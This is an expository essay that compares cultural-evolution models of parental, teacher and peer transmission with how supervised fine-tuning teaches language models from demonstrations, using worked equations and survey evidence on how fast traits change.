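# Parental, teacher and peer transmission as models of how language models learn from demonstrations

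## The three paths of cultural learning and how models are trained on demonstrations

Cultural evolution is the study of how beliefs, skills and habits change over time as people learn them from one another. Researchers sort this learning by its source, which may be a parent, a teacher or a peer, and in their mathematical models the source affects how fast a habit spreads and how long it lasts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn habits from others. Developers collect examples of good answers, written by hired writers or other models, and train a model to answer in the same way. Few authors, if any, have used the theory of cultural evolution to ask whether these examples act on a model as a parent, a teacher or a peer acts on a person, so anyone who draws the comparison has to infer most of it from the theory's definitions.

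### Parents, teachers and peers

*Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) defines a cultural trait as any trait that passes from one individual to another by learning. Beliefs, values, habits and skills can all be cultural traits. Most traits come in competing versions, which researchers call variants. For example, eating with chopsticks and eating with a fork are variants of one trait. The mathematical models track the share of a population that holds each variant.

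The theory grew out of a dispute in the early 1970s, when the psychologist Arthur Jensen and the physicist William Shockley were arguing in public that intelligence is mainly genetic. Their chief evidence was heritability, a statistic computed from how closely relatives resemble one another. But children also learn from their parents, which also makes relatives alike. Shen and Feldman (2021), in *Cultural versus biological inheritance*, recount how two Stanford geneticists, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, set out in 1972 to work out how much of the resemblance learning could produce. Their 1973 paper showed that direct transmission from parents to children could make a trait look highly heritable with no genes involved. For this work, they had to distinguish among the people a child might learn from, and they named three paths.

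Vertical transmission is learning from one's parents. In Stanford News' *Q&A with Stanford’s Marcus Feldman on the extension of biology through culture*, Feldman gives religious attitudes and political preferences as examples.

Oblique transmission is learning from people in one's parents' generation other than one's parents. Schoolteachers are the usual example, but it also happens outside schools. In *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024) report on one set of interviews with adolescent boys among the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers of the Congo Basin. Of these boys, 78 percent said they had learned spear hunting from adults other than their parents, and 19 percent named their fathers.

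Horizontal transmission is learning from members of one's own generation. Here Feldman's examples are tastes in entertainment, food and clothing.

The terms "vertical" and "horizontal" transmission come from epidemiology, according to the textbook chapter *Vertical and horizontal transmission*. A vertical infection passes from mother to child during pregnancy or birth, and a horizontal one passes between people by other routes. Cultural evolutionists borrowed some of the reasoning along with the terms. *Semes and Genes in Africa* (Hewlett, De Silvestri and Guglielmino, 2002) describes horizontal transmission as a kind of contagion, in which people are more likely to adopt a trait the more often they meet someone who carries it. Humans pass on genes only vertically, which is why geneticists found vertical learning the easiest path to model and why observers most easily mistake it for biological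 inheritance.

Cultural learning is classified by whether the source belongs to the learner's generation and whether the source is the learner's parent. Neither is always clear-cut, even for people. Generations overlap, and *Vertical and horizontal cultural transmission*, a modelling tutorial, notes that this blurs the line between oblique and horizontal learning. An older cousin, for example, could count as either kind of source. Parents can also learn from their children, as when daughters persuade them to buy greener products.

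Usage has also drifted, which matters for extending the scheme to machines. Hewlett, De Silvestri and Guglielmino (2002) count oblique learning as a kind of horizontal transmission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* uses "oblique" for learning from peers and authority figures alike. Many studies group parents and other elders as "vertical", and *Context congruence*, a study of associative learning and culture, likewise uses the word for anything that passes from experts to novices. An expert who writes answers for a model to copy is therefore a vertical source under this last convention but a horizontal one under the 2002 convention. A classification of demonstrations means little unless its author states which definitions it uses, and the original three-way division is the safest choice because it keeps parents, teachers and peers apart.

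### One teacher, or a whole camp

The number of people on each side matters too. In one-to-many transmission, many learners copy one person, such as a teacher or a leader. In many-to-one, or concerted, transmission, many people press the same trait on one learner.

Oblique transmission can come from a teacher in front of a class or from a village correcting a child, and the theory predicts opposite effects for the two. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, explain that a single influential figure can drive rapid change, because each new figure reshapes the generation that follows. If a teacher switches to a new method of long division, thirty pupils switch too. A community that agrees on its religion or politics tends instead to produce uniformity and lasting traditions. A child who meets the same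 demand from everyone has no dissenting example to copy, and an innovator would have to persuade much of the group before it began to press the new variant on anyone.

Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues describe concerted transmission in a hunter-gatherer camp. When a child refuses to share food or hits another child, everyone nearby may make sounds of disgust at once. The pressure can also last for days or months, as in adolescent initiation ceremonies. Because other children join in with the adults, concerted transmission can be partly oblique and partly horizontal, so the number of people teaching doesn't determine which generation they belong to.

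### What the theory predicts

The textbook prediction is that traits people learn from their parents (vertical transmission) change slowly, while traits they learn from their peers (horizontal transmission) change quickly. It is credited to Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), which worked out the mathematics of each path. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the book for the claim that horizontal transmission produces faster cultural change than vertical. Looking back 36 years later, Feldman called learning from parents "very conservative in terms of rates of change". The usual explanation is that a learner has two parents but can copy any number of peers, but this holds only under certain conditions. In their table of mechanisms, Hewlett, De Silvestri and Guglielmino describe the rate of change as "slow" for vertical transmission but say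 only that it "can be rapid" for horizontal.

The phrase "change slowly" also covers both persistence, which is how well a learner's existing trait survives later influence, and turnover, which is how fast variants replace one another in a population. Tamariz and colleagues credit parents with both strong persistence and slow turnover, saying that parental influence lasts through a person's life and acts as a "stabiliser" of culture from one generation to the next. But one can occur without the other. If everyone in a village learns a children's game by the age of eight and forgets it by forty, the game has poor persistence in each villager but could still last for centuries.

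Feldman's account of China shows that turnover can differ greatly between traits in one population. After the government introduced fertility control, early surveys found that people wanted about three children. Within perhaps a generation, the majority wanted two or fewer. The wish for a son, which Feldman ties to carrying on the family name and to burial rituals, changed little in the same period. Feldman does not assign either attitude to a path of transmission in that passage, so the case illustrates turnover but does not test the prediction.

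Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, a human ecologist, added the psychology of the learner in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They argued that people are more likely to copy common behaviors and successful or prestigious people. Their best-known example is conformist bias, people's tendency to adopt the most common variant more often than they would by copying at random. If 70 percent of a population eats with chopsticks, a newcomer who copies a random person has a 70 percent chance of using them. A newcomer is conformist in this sense only if their chance is higher than 70 percent.

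Hewlett and colleagues regard conformist bias and concerted transmission as almost opposites, though they are easy to confuse because the majority gets its way in both. A conformist learner looks around and decides what to copy, whereas in concerted transmission the group decides what the learner must learn, as when the camp shows disgust at a child who won't share.

### How developers train a language model

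A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the probabilities improve by some measure. Developers usually train a model in three stages, each with a different measure.

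Pretraining comes first and uses most of the training text. The developer runs the model over a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, and at each point adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model has learned grammar, a great many facts and a wide range of styles, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists.

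Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is the stage that matters most here. The developer assembles a set of demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a response that the model should learn to reproduce. People may write the responses, or another model may, in which case engineers speak of distillation. Call the prompts x₁ to x_N and the responses y₁ to y_N, and write θ for the weights. SFT looks for the weights that minimise

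L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response yᵢ given prompt xᵢ. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so the minus sign makes the loss positive or zero, and the loss falls towards zero as the demonstrated responses become more probable. SFT minimises the average negative log probability of the demonstrated responses.

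An example with invented numbers illustrates the formula. The prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and the demonstrated response is "About ten minutes." If we treat the response as four tokens ("About", "ten", "minutes" and the full stop), its probability is the product of the token probabilities, each of which the model computes from the prompt and the preceding tokens. If the base model gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.50, the product is 0.002, and the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the product, is about 6.2. The developer then trains the model on this demonstration and thousands of others, adjusting the weights until the four probabilities are 0.50, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.90. The product is now 0.162, and the loss on this demonstration is about 1.8. The model has become more likely to give this answer about eggs and to answer briefly, although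 nobody gave it a rule about either.

SFT adjusts some tokens more than others. A model computes a raw score for each possible token before converting the scores to probabilities, and training raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to one minus that token's probability. In the base model, that quantity is 0.95 for "About" and only 0.20 for "minutes". SFT therefore changes the model most where the writer did something to which the base model had given a low probability, such as answering straight away, and it leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining unchanged.

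The formula also implies that, in theory, SFT is unbiased copying by the standard of the chopsticks example. It reproduces each variant at its frequency among the writers, with no extra weight for the majority. Suppose that 70 of 100 writers answer the egg question with "About ten minutes" and 30 with "Try nine minutes". If the model gives the first answer probability q and the second 1 − q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.7. Actual models rarely see one prompt a hundred times and need not match the proportions. A developer can also produce a conformist result after training by setting the model always to output its most likely token, which makes it answer "About ten minutes" every time.

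Preference training usually follows. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person or another model judges which is better. In one common method, the developer trains a second model to predict these judgments, then adjusts the first so that its responses score well. In another, the developer trains the model directly on the judged pairs. Both methods change the model's weights based on judgments of complete answers, often the model's own, whereas SFT changes them to fit an answer that someone else supplied. If preference training has a human counterpart in the theory, it seems closer to the camp reacting to a child who has kept the food than to the hunter showing a boy how to hold a spear. A released model's habits may come from any of the three training stages, so an experimenter has to compare the model before and after SFT to find out what the demonstrations did.

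A demonstration could be compared to any of the three paths. A language model has no parents in the ordinary sense and no year-group, so the best match depends on what counts as a parent and a generation. To see whether the predictions about persistence carry over, we can ask whether a habit from SFT survives when the same model is trained further. For turnover, we can ask how fast such habits spread and replace one another across many models.

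## Why parental traits are expected to change slowly, and when they do not

The prediction that parental traits change slowly and peer traits quickly comes from equations, but these support a narrower claim than the textbook one. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* draws the same contrast for other animals, stating that vertical (parental) cultures can be "very stable" and horizontal (peer) ones "highly labile".

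### Learning from two parents

Take a trait with two variants, A and B, and let p be the share of the population that holds A. Each child learns from a mother and a father drawn at random from the previous generation. If the parents agree, the child adopts their variant. If they disagree, the child leans towards A by an amount s, which runs from 0 (no lean) to 1 (the child always takes A). A might be a more effective tool or a more memorable story. *Model 6*, the chapter on vertical and horizontal transmission in an online modelling tutorial, follows Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman in listing the four possible couples:

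| Mother | Father | Share of couples | Chance that the child adopts A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | p² | 1 |
| A | B | p(1 − p) | 1/2 + s/2 |
| B | A | p(1 − p) | 1/2 + s/2 |
| B | B | (1 − p)² | 0 |

To find the share of the next generation that holds A, written p′, we multiply the last two columns and add up the rows:

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)(1/2 + s/2) = p + s p(1 − p)

Only couples who disagree can change anything, and such couples are scarce when A is rare. Suppose that 1 percent of people hold A and that s is 0.1, so that a child of divided parents takes A 55 percent of the time. Then

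p′ = 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.01099

In a population of 100,000, the number of people who hold A rises from 1,000 to 1,099. The share grows by about 10 percent a generation while A is rare and levels off as fewer people are left who hold B, which gives an S-shaped curve. If we repeat the calculation, A passes half of the population in the 48th generation, which takes 1,200 years at 25 years to a generation.

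Real couples often share opinions, which slows the spread further. If a fraction a of couples always agree, the formula becomes p′ = p + s p(1 − p)(1 − a). With a at 0.4, a rare A grows by about 6 percent a generation instead of 10. If all couples agree, A never spreads, however much children would have preferred it, because no child sees both variants at home. The same effect can slow change among peers, because it depends on how similar the observed people are. A teenager whose friends all share the teenager's opinions would see no alternative to adopt.

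### Adding peers

In *Model 6*, children learn from their parents first and then from one another. Each child observes n members of the same generation. A child who holds B switches to A with probability s if at least one of those n peers holds A, and a child who already holds A keeps it. The chance that none of the n peers holds A is (1 − p′)ⁿ, so the share after this second round of learning, p″, is

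p″ = p′ + (1 − p′) s (1 − (1 − p′)ⁿ)

To see what the peers add by themselves, let the parents have no lean, so that p′ is still 0.01 when the children start to copy one another. With s at 0.1 and one peer,

p″ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01099

This is the same number as with two parents. With five peers, the chance of seeing at least one A rises from 0.01 to about 0.049, and p″ is about 0.0149. The gain in one generation is almost five times as large. If we repeat this calculation, A passes half of the population in the 14th generation instead of the 48th. With a thousand people to observe, nearly every child would see at least one A, and the share would jump from 1 percent to almost 11 percent in one generation.

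The formula does not include age, so observing five aunts and uncles or five schoolteachers would give the same result as observing five peers. Change is faster with more people to observe, and peers matter only because a child usually has more of them than parents. The number of contractors would matter in the same way for a language model that copies their answers, whether we call them parents, teachers or peers.

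The textbook chapter *Vertical and horizontal transmission* reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different rule, under which each peer who holds A has a separate chance of persuading the learner. In its simulations of 5,000 people, two peers spread A about as fast as two parents, and five peers spread it faster. Matching the parents takes two peers here, rather than one as before, because the chapter gives children of divided parents a 60 percent chance of taking A instead of 55 percent.

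The peer formula also favours peers by assuming that they can convert a child from B to A but never from A to B. The tutorial explains that one could imagine people who have tried A and know it is better. It acknowledges that this may weight horizontal transmission unfairly, and invites readers to change the rule.

Parents and peers can also influence a child in opposite directions, as when parents discourage smoking and friends encourage it. One example in *Model 6* sets the parental lean to −0.2, which favours not smoking, and the peer influence to 0.1 with five peers, and assumes that 10 percent of couples always agree. Smoking starts at 1 percent, rises, and settles at about 61 percent. At that level, parental influence lowers the share by about 4.3 percentage points in each generation and peer influence raises it by the same amount. The mixture is stable because peer influence has the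 larger effect if the share drifts down, and parental influence does if it drifts up. With many peers and the same peer influence, everyone ends up smoking unless the parental lean against it, after the allowance for like-minded couples, is stronger than about 0.11.

### When neither variant is better

Both formulas predict change only when one variant is favoured. If s is zero, only chance can shift the shares. This matters because many traits, such as the pattern on a pot, may have no advantage over their rivals. Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011), in *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, worked out how the paths of transmission affect change in this case. Feldman also co-wrote the 1981 book, so this correction to the textbook account came partly from one of its founders.

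The model has a population of fixed size N. At each step, one newborn arrives and copies somebody, and then somebody else dies. Generations overlap, so there are no separate year-groups, and copying an elder or a peer means copying a random member of the population. Under vertical transmission, the newborn copies a parent. If all members are equally likely to become parents, the parent is also a random member, so all three paths have exactly the same dynamics.

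Suppose one person invents a new variant in a population of 25, about the average size of a hunter-gatherer band. At each step, the newborn copies the inventor with probability 1/25, and the inventor dies with the same probability. Gains and losses are equally likely, and each of the 25 people's variants has the same chance of taking over. The innovation's fixation probability, the chance that it spreads to the whole population, is therefore 1/25, or 0.04.

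Aoki and colleagues define the long-run rate of cultural change as the number of innovations per generation that go on to reach fixation:

R = N u π₁

Here u is the number of innovations each person makes per generation, and π₁ is the fixation probability of an innovation that starts with one person. With random copying π₁ is 1/N, so the population size cancels and R, the long-run rate of change, equals u whether children copy parents, teachers or peers. A bigger population produces more innovations, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of fixation.

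The usual belief that horizontal transmission is faster comes, they argue, from models with separate generations, where peers can copy one another many times before the next generation is born, while parents pass on their variants only once. If so, the speed comes from repetition as well as from the number of people observed.

A later simulation study, *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* (Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato, 2017), shows how much repetition can matter. It modelled populations of 25 to 100 people in five age groups, again with variants that had no advantage. It measured turnover by the average time a variant stayed the most common before another overtook it. Turnover was slowest under vertical transmission, faster under oblique transmission and fastest under horizontal transmission.

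The paths in the simulation differed in how often people learned, which may explain why this ranking appears to contradict Aoki and colleagues. People copied vertical traits once, at birth, and never revised them. They also started with a parent's variant of the other traits, but then copied somebody else between 2.5 and 5 more times on average. Each act of copying had a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing a random variant instead, so relearned traits had more opportunities to mutate, which is equivalent to raising u in the formula for R. Traits that people copied from anyone of any age changed about as fast as traits they copied from peers, which again suggests that copying peers in particular does not speed up change.

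Oblique transmission was slower for a different reason. The oldest people in the simulation could influence everyone younger, so their variants spread down through the age groups and made the population more uniform. As a result, vertical and oblique transmission were hard to tell apart. When copying was frequent and error-prone, the distributions of turnover times for vertical and horizontal transmission did not overlap, but those for vertical and oblique transmission overlapped by 39 percent. Slow turnover is therefore not enough to show that people learned a trait from their parents.

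### A single teacher

Earlier writers often described one-to-many transmission as "very rapid". Aoki and colleagues tested this with an extreme case in which every newborn copies the same member of the population, the teacher. When the teacher dies, a random survivor takes over the role.

An innovation that starts with the teacher now has a fixation probability of (N + 1)/2N, which is 0.52 in a population of 25. One that starts with anyone else has a probability of 1/2N, or 0.02, half of what it would have under random copying. An ordinary inventor's idea can spread only if the inventor, or somebody else who holds it, becomes the teacher in time. Suppose that all 25 people make one innovation per generation. Then the number that reach fixation is

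R = 1 × 0.52 + 24 × 0.02 = 1

Random copying gives the same rate. The teacher's ideas do much better, the other 24 people's ideas do worse, and the two effects cancel exactly. The rate rises only if the teacher is more innovative than everybody else, and even then it rises less than one might expect. R is 1.52 if the teacher makes twice as many innovations as each other person, and about 5.7 if the teacher makes ten times as many. Aoki and colleagues leave open whether real teachers are more innovative. Teachers may know more and have more outside contacts, but non-teachers may be more willing to experiment.

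The older claim is right about how quickly a replacement happens once it starts. In the population of 25, a teacher's innovation that reaches fixation takes about 4 generations on average to do so, while a successful innovation under random copying takes 24. Thirty pupils switch to a new method of long division at once when their teacher does, but they then keep that method until the teacher changes it again or a different teacher takes over, so replacements are quick but not frequent. A population observed during a replacement would therefore seem fast-changing, even if few replacements occurred over a thousand generations.

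Seki and Ihara (2012), in *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission*, asked what happens if holders are more likely to keep some variants than others. They let the quality of innovations vary at random, again in a population of 25. When innovations were typically better than the existing variant, the average fixation probability was 0.225 if each learner copied a random individual and 0.057 if everyone copied a teacher. When innovations were typically worse, the probabilities were 0.024 and 0.029 respectively. Copying a teacher therefore slowed the adoption of good innovations and slightly sped up the adoption of poor ones, plausibly because pupils take whatever the teacher has, so a variant's quality has less influence on whether it spreads.

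### How learners choose whom to copy

In all of these models, learners ignore how common a variant is and how successful its holders are. Boyd and Richerson argued that people pay attention to both, and the resulting biases can affect the rate of change far more than the path of transmission does.

Conformist bias is the easier of the two to put into numbers. In *Model 5*, from the same tutorial, a learner observes three people. If two of them hold A, a learner who copies at random adopts A with probability 2/3. A conformist adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the learner always follows the majority). If only one of the three holds A, the probability falls from 1/3 to 1/3 − D/3. Adding up all the possible trios gives

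p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is negative whenever p is below one half, so conformity makes any minority variant less common. With p at 0.01 and D at 0.1, A's share of the population falls by about 0.00097 in a generation. This almost cancels the gain of 0.00099 that A made earlier, when children preferred it with a strength of 0.1. If the conformist bias is twice as strong as the preference, A declines unless at least roughly a quarter of the population already holds it. Once A's share passes one half, the factor becomes positive and conformity helps A replace B.

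Aoki and colleagues studied a stronger version, in which newborns nearly always follow the majority of the people they sample. They class it as a kind of many-to-one transmission, but the learner chooses, so their result should not be applied to the concerted pressure of a hunter-gatherer camp. Suppose that a newborn samples three people out of 25. A lone innovator can never be the majority of three, so the innovation can begin to spread only if a newborn makes a rare mistake. The chance that the newborn samples the innovator is 0.12, and the chance of then adopting the minority variant is 0.001, so the overall chance is 0.00012. The innovator has a 0.04 chance of dying in the same time step. The fixation probability is about 1 in 10 million.

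They also modelled the opposite bias, a preference for novelty, in which newborns adopt the new variant if at least one of the people they sample holds it. The table compares results for a population of 25 in which everyone innovates equally often and newborns with either bias sample three people. The last column gives R for one innovation per person per generation.

| Copying rule | Fixation probability of a lone innovation | Generations to fixation, when it succeeds | Innovations fixed per generation |
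|---|---|---|---|
| Random copying (vertical, oblique or horizontal) | 0.04 | 24 | 1 |
| Everyone copies one teacher | 0.52 if the teacher's, 0.02 if not | 4.1 if the teacher's, 5.1 if not | 1 |
| Conformist bias | 0.0000001 | 9.4 | 0.0000025 |
| Taste for novelty | 0.70 | 4.9 | 17.5 |

In the models of Aoki and colleagues, whether learners copy parents, elders or peers makes no difference to the rate of change, but switching from conformity to novelty-seeking multiplies it by about seven million. Aoki and colleagues chose extreme rules and warn that their values are useful only for comparison. A milder form of conformity would give higher rates, though a mild conformist bias also slowed turnover in simulations by Kandler and colleagues. When novelty-seeking newborns sample two people, a new variant reaches fixation nearly half the time, even if it makes its holders die somewhat sooner.

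Prestige bias depends on who holds a variant rather than on the variant itself. It is a form of indirect bias, which *Model 4* describes as learners copying some people more readily than others, perhaps because those people are successful or old. A prestigious person could be a parent, a teacher or a classmate, so this bias can operate in all three paths. If everybody admires the same few people, transmission is close to one-to-many. Roughly as with teachers, what those people adopt should then spread quickly, and how often new variants spread should depend on how often those people adopt them.

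Conformity and the imitation of successful people both require several people to choose among. Two parents can't form a majority against each other, and they give a learner very few examples of success to compare. Both biases therefore depend on learning from nonparents, as McElreath and Strimling (2008) point out in *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*. A learner who looks beyond the family can follow rules that speed up change or rules that nearly stop it. This helps to explain why horizontal transmission "can be rapid", as Hewlett and colleagues cautiously put it, but need not be.

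Conformity may also explain some of the stability that people credit to parents. McElreath and Strimling note that if children learned only from their parents, a small amount of migration would be enough to blend neighbouring groups culturally, as it does genetically. Conformity can keep such groups distinct, because conformist newcomers drop their minority habits. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) connects conformity with lasting differences between groups.

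### When parents are worth copying

So far, the path of transmission has been taken as given. McElreath and Strimling asked why a species would evolve to copy parents. In their models, only one behavior suits the environment at any time. The environment changes between generations with probability u (which no longer stands for the innovation rate here), and each change makes all existing behavior obsolete. Some individuals work out the right behavior for themselves, at some loss of fitness. Others copy one of their parents, and the rest copy a random adult who is not a parent. A gene determines which of these three ways each individual learns, and natural selection acts on the gene.

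The advantage of copying parents comes from a cue that every child has. The child exists, so its parents managed to reproduce, and people who behave well may have more children. The paper illustrates this with three couples. In the first, both partners have the right behavior, and they have four children. In the second, one partner has it, and they have three. In the third, neither has it, and they have two. If each of the nine children copies one parent at random, the average chance of learning the right behavior is

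(4 × 1 + 3 × 1/2 + 2 × 0) / 9 ≈ 0.61

If each child instead copies a random adult from the other two couples, the chance is

(4 × 1/4 + 3 × 2/4 + 2 × 3/4) / 9 ≈ 0.44

Half of the adults have the right behavior, but they have more than half of the children because they reproduce more successfully. Parents have therefore already been partly selected for the right behavior.

This cue works only for behavior that affects how many children people have. In a second model, the right behavior helps a child survive to adulthood, and all families are the same size. Being born is then no evidence of whether one's parents had the right behavior, and selection doesn't favor copying them unless they are easier to copy accurately than other adults. McElreath and Strimling therefore predict that mothers will tend to copy their own mothers in caring for children but will show no such preference when learning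 to forage.

Copying parents is a disadvantage when the environment has just changed, because only those who worked out the new behavior for themselves have it. Children who copy tend to have parents who also copied, because the tendency is inherited, and those parents learned the old behavior. Copying a random adult gives a better chance of reaching one of the innovators. In the paper's worked example, a child who copies a parent picks up the new behavior 1 time in 10, compared with 2 times in 10 for a child who copies someone else. Parents catch up over several generations, but if the environment changes again first, the children who copy them do worse on average.

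The balance depends on how stable the environment is. In the fertility model, copying parents can displace the other two strategies if u, the probability that the environment changes in a given generation, is smaller than the proportional reduction in fertility from learning independently. If independent learning reduces a person's fertility by 7 percent, for example, the environment must change in fewer than 7 percent of generations. Parental teaching therefore suits knowledge that stays useful for a very long time, such as how to navigate by the stars, but not knowledge that soon goes out of date, such as where the fish are.

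The textbook prediction could therefore hold for another reason. If people rely on their parents mainly for things that rarely need to change, parental traits will change slowly even if learning from parents does not itself slow change. The stability of the subject would cause both the choice of teacher and the slow change. McElreath and Strimling don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their result, and it complicates field tests of the prediction that compare parental traits with peer traits.

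A trait that increases fertility, such as a custom of having large families, could even spread faster from parents than from other adults. *Vertical and oblique cultural transmission fluctuating in time and in space* (Ram, Liberman and Feldman, 2019) models a variant that children don't prefer but that gives its holders more offspring. A child copies a parent with probability ρ (vertical transmission) and a random adult otherwise (oblique transmission). Parents who hold the variant have more children to pass it to, whereas the random adults are drawn from the whole population, including people with few children or none. In the paper's terms, oblique transmission masks part of the population from selection. If the variant starts at 1 percent and increases fertility by 10 percent, purely vertical transmission raises its share to about 1.1 percent in one generation, while purely oblique transmission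 leaves it at 1 percent.

### Persistence and turnover

Saying that a parental trait "resists replacement" can mean that it persists in one learner or that it changes slowly across a population. The equations model change across a population. They include assumptions about persistence in a learner but don't predict it.

The model of Aoki and colleagues shows most clearly that a population's traits can change quickly even when individuals never change theirs. Each newborn copies a variant once and keeps it until death, whatever the transmission path or copying rule, so all change comes from births and deaths. Turnover still ranges from almost nothing under conformity to 17.5 innovations per generation when newborns prefer novel variants.

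Kandler and colleagues assumed in their simulation that people keep vertical traits, those learned from parents, for life but may revise any others. Persistence differs between the paths only because of this assumption. It is a reasonable way to isolate each path, but it means the simulation can't be evidence that habits learned from parents are harder to change. If people revised those habits as often as others, the main reason for the slow turnover would disappear.

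The smoking example shows the reverse combination, in which turnover stops although persistence is imperfect. The share of smokers stays at about 61 percent while conditions hold, but in each generation about one person in 23 takes up smoking from friends after learning from their parents not to smoke. A survey of the population would show a stable tradition, even though interviews would show that many people had abandoned what their parents taught them.

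Persistence can also speed up turnover. In *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*, Pontus Strimling, Magnus Enquist and Kimmo Eriksson point out that people acquire their genes once but can abandon a cultural trait and pick it up again, so a trait's success depends on both how well it spreads and how well people retain it. If each singer teaches a song to two people a year but drops it after one year, each singer produces two new singers. A lullaby that each singer teaches to only one person every two years but keeps singing for thirty years produces fifteen, so it would spread further. Strimling and colleagues find that when individuals have many opportunities to learn, a single index of success works whether transmission is vertical, oblique or horizontal.

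Seki and Ihara include the same idea in their model. A "death" in the model can be a literal death or what they call a cultural death, in which a living person gives up one variant and copies another. In the cultural sense, a better innovation is one that people are less likely to give up. Their example is a tool that works equally well with or without elaborate decoration. People are more likely to stop making the decorated version because it takes more effort. When innovations are typically easier to keep than the variant they compete with, their average fixation probability under one-to-one copying rises from 0.04 to 0.225. So a variant that people tend to keep is more likely to replace its rival if it is new, and takes longer to be replaced if it is old.

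Modellers need a separate parameter to study persistence itself. *The Big Man Mechanism*, a study of how prestigious leaders promote cooperation, includes one. Followers copy their leader's behavior in the moment, but they keep it only with a certain probability. Otherwise they return to what they learned while growing up and pass that on to the next generation. When the probability is zero, a leader can change how everyone behaves today without affecting what the next generation learns, while a probability of one means the copied behavior fully replaces the childhood habit. The equations work for any value in between, so only observations of actual learners can determine how strongly an early habit holds.

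## Whether the prediction holds among people

To test whether traits learned from parents change more slowly than traits learned from peers, researchers would have to establish who people learned a set of traits from, then follow those traits in the same population for decades. None of the best-known studies does this. Some measure how closely people resemble their parents and friends, some record who teaches whom, and some compare customs across societies to infer how people probably learned them. These studies provide evidence about which traits people learn from their parents, but very little about how fast those traits change.

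### Students, parents and friends

For *Theory and Observation in Cultural Transmission* (1982), Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues asked Stanford undergraduates 38 questions about religion, politics, sports, entertainment, beliefs and habits. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student attended church or believed in UFOs. The students then recruited their parents, a male friend and a female friend to answer the same questions. Both parents replied for 203 students, and both friends for 98.

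Tamariz and colleagues summarise the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Students resembled their parents most in religion (0.57) and politics (0.32). Correlations with friends were generally lower, between 0.05 and 0.20, but slightly higher than those with parents for sports and beliefs. According to *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, the two parents' effects were mostly additive, with no extra effect when both held the same variant. The two-parent equation in the previous section makes a similar assumption when neither variant is favoured.

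Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues concluded that religion and politics are "mostly determined in the family", and that this guarantees high stability. "Mostly" seems too strong for politics, since a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation among students. They also deduced the stability from the theory, since a survey taken at one time can't show whether anything changed.

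Tamariz and colleagues ran an updated version at the University of Western Australia between 2020 and 2023. They surveyed 1,905 students and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends, and grouped the answers into eight domains. Parents and friends often agree with each other, so a simple correlation between students and one group may partly reflect the other. To separate the two, they used path analysis, which estimates how strongly students' scores follow their parents' scores when their friends' scores are held fixed, and the reverse. This required answers from at least one parent and one friend of each student, which left 582 students.

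| Domain | Link to parents | Link to friends | Variation explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.52 | 0.27 | 44% |
| Politics | 0.31 | 0.30 | 21% |
| Environmentalism | 0.23 | 0.28 | 17% |
| Health habits | 0.22 | 0.26 | 14% |
| Social life | 0.16 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Screen use | 0.15 | 0.22 | 8% |
| Music | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1% |
| Reading | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1% |

Only religiosity is clearly more strongly related to parents than to friends. Politics, the other family trait in the Stanford survey, is related equally to both. Social life and screen use are slightly more related to friends. Music is almost unrelated to friends, which is surprising because Feldman gave tastes in entertainment as an example of what people learn from peers. But the survey asked how much students listened to music and enjoyed it, and friends may have more influence on which music they like.

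The prediction compares traits learned from parents with traits learned from peers, and most of these domains fit neither category. Even with perfect data on rates of change, the survey would offer one good example of a parental trait and two weak examples of peer traits.

The links also may not reflect learning. Parents and children share genes, and Tamariz and colleagues cite twin studies that find strong genetic influence on religiosity in adults, though not in children. McElreath and Strimling cite a review of research on traits such as personality, which found little or no resemblance between parents and children after accounting for genes. Friends often choose each other because they already agree. Shared genes therefore make parents look more influential than they are, as choice does for friends, and the survey can't show which effect is larger. Children may also influence their parents,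 especially on environmental questions.

McElreath and Strimling also object that students may have learned from people the survey left out. A Catholic student with Catholic parents has probably also had a Catholic priest, and perhaps Catholic teachers and neighbours. The Australian data support this worry. Students' friends resembled the students' grandparents in religion, although most of these friends and grandparents presumably had little contact with each other. Tamariz and colleagues infer that the population is clustered by religion. In such a cluster, a strong correlation between students and their parents could come partly from concerted transmission by the whole community.

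The sample has limits too. All the students attended one university and took part for study credit, 72 percent were women, and 722 students recruited nobody.

### Resemblance and change

Even if the links do reflect learning from parents, they wouldn't show that parental traits change slowly. If every student went to church exactly half as often as their parents, the correlation between the generations would be perfect, but attendance would halve with each generation.

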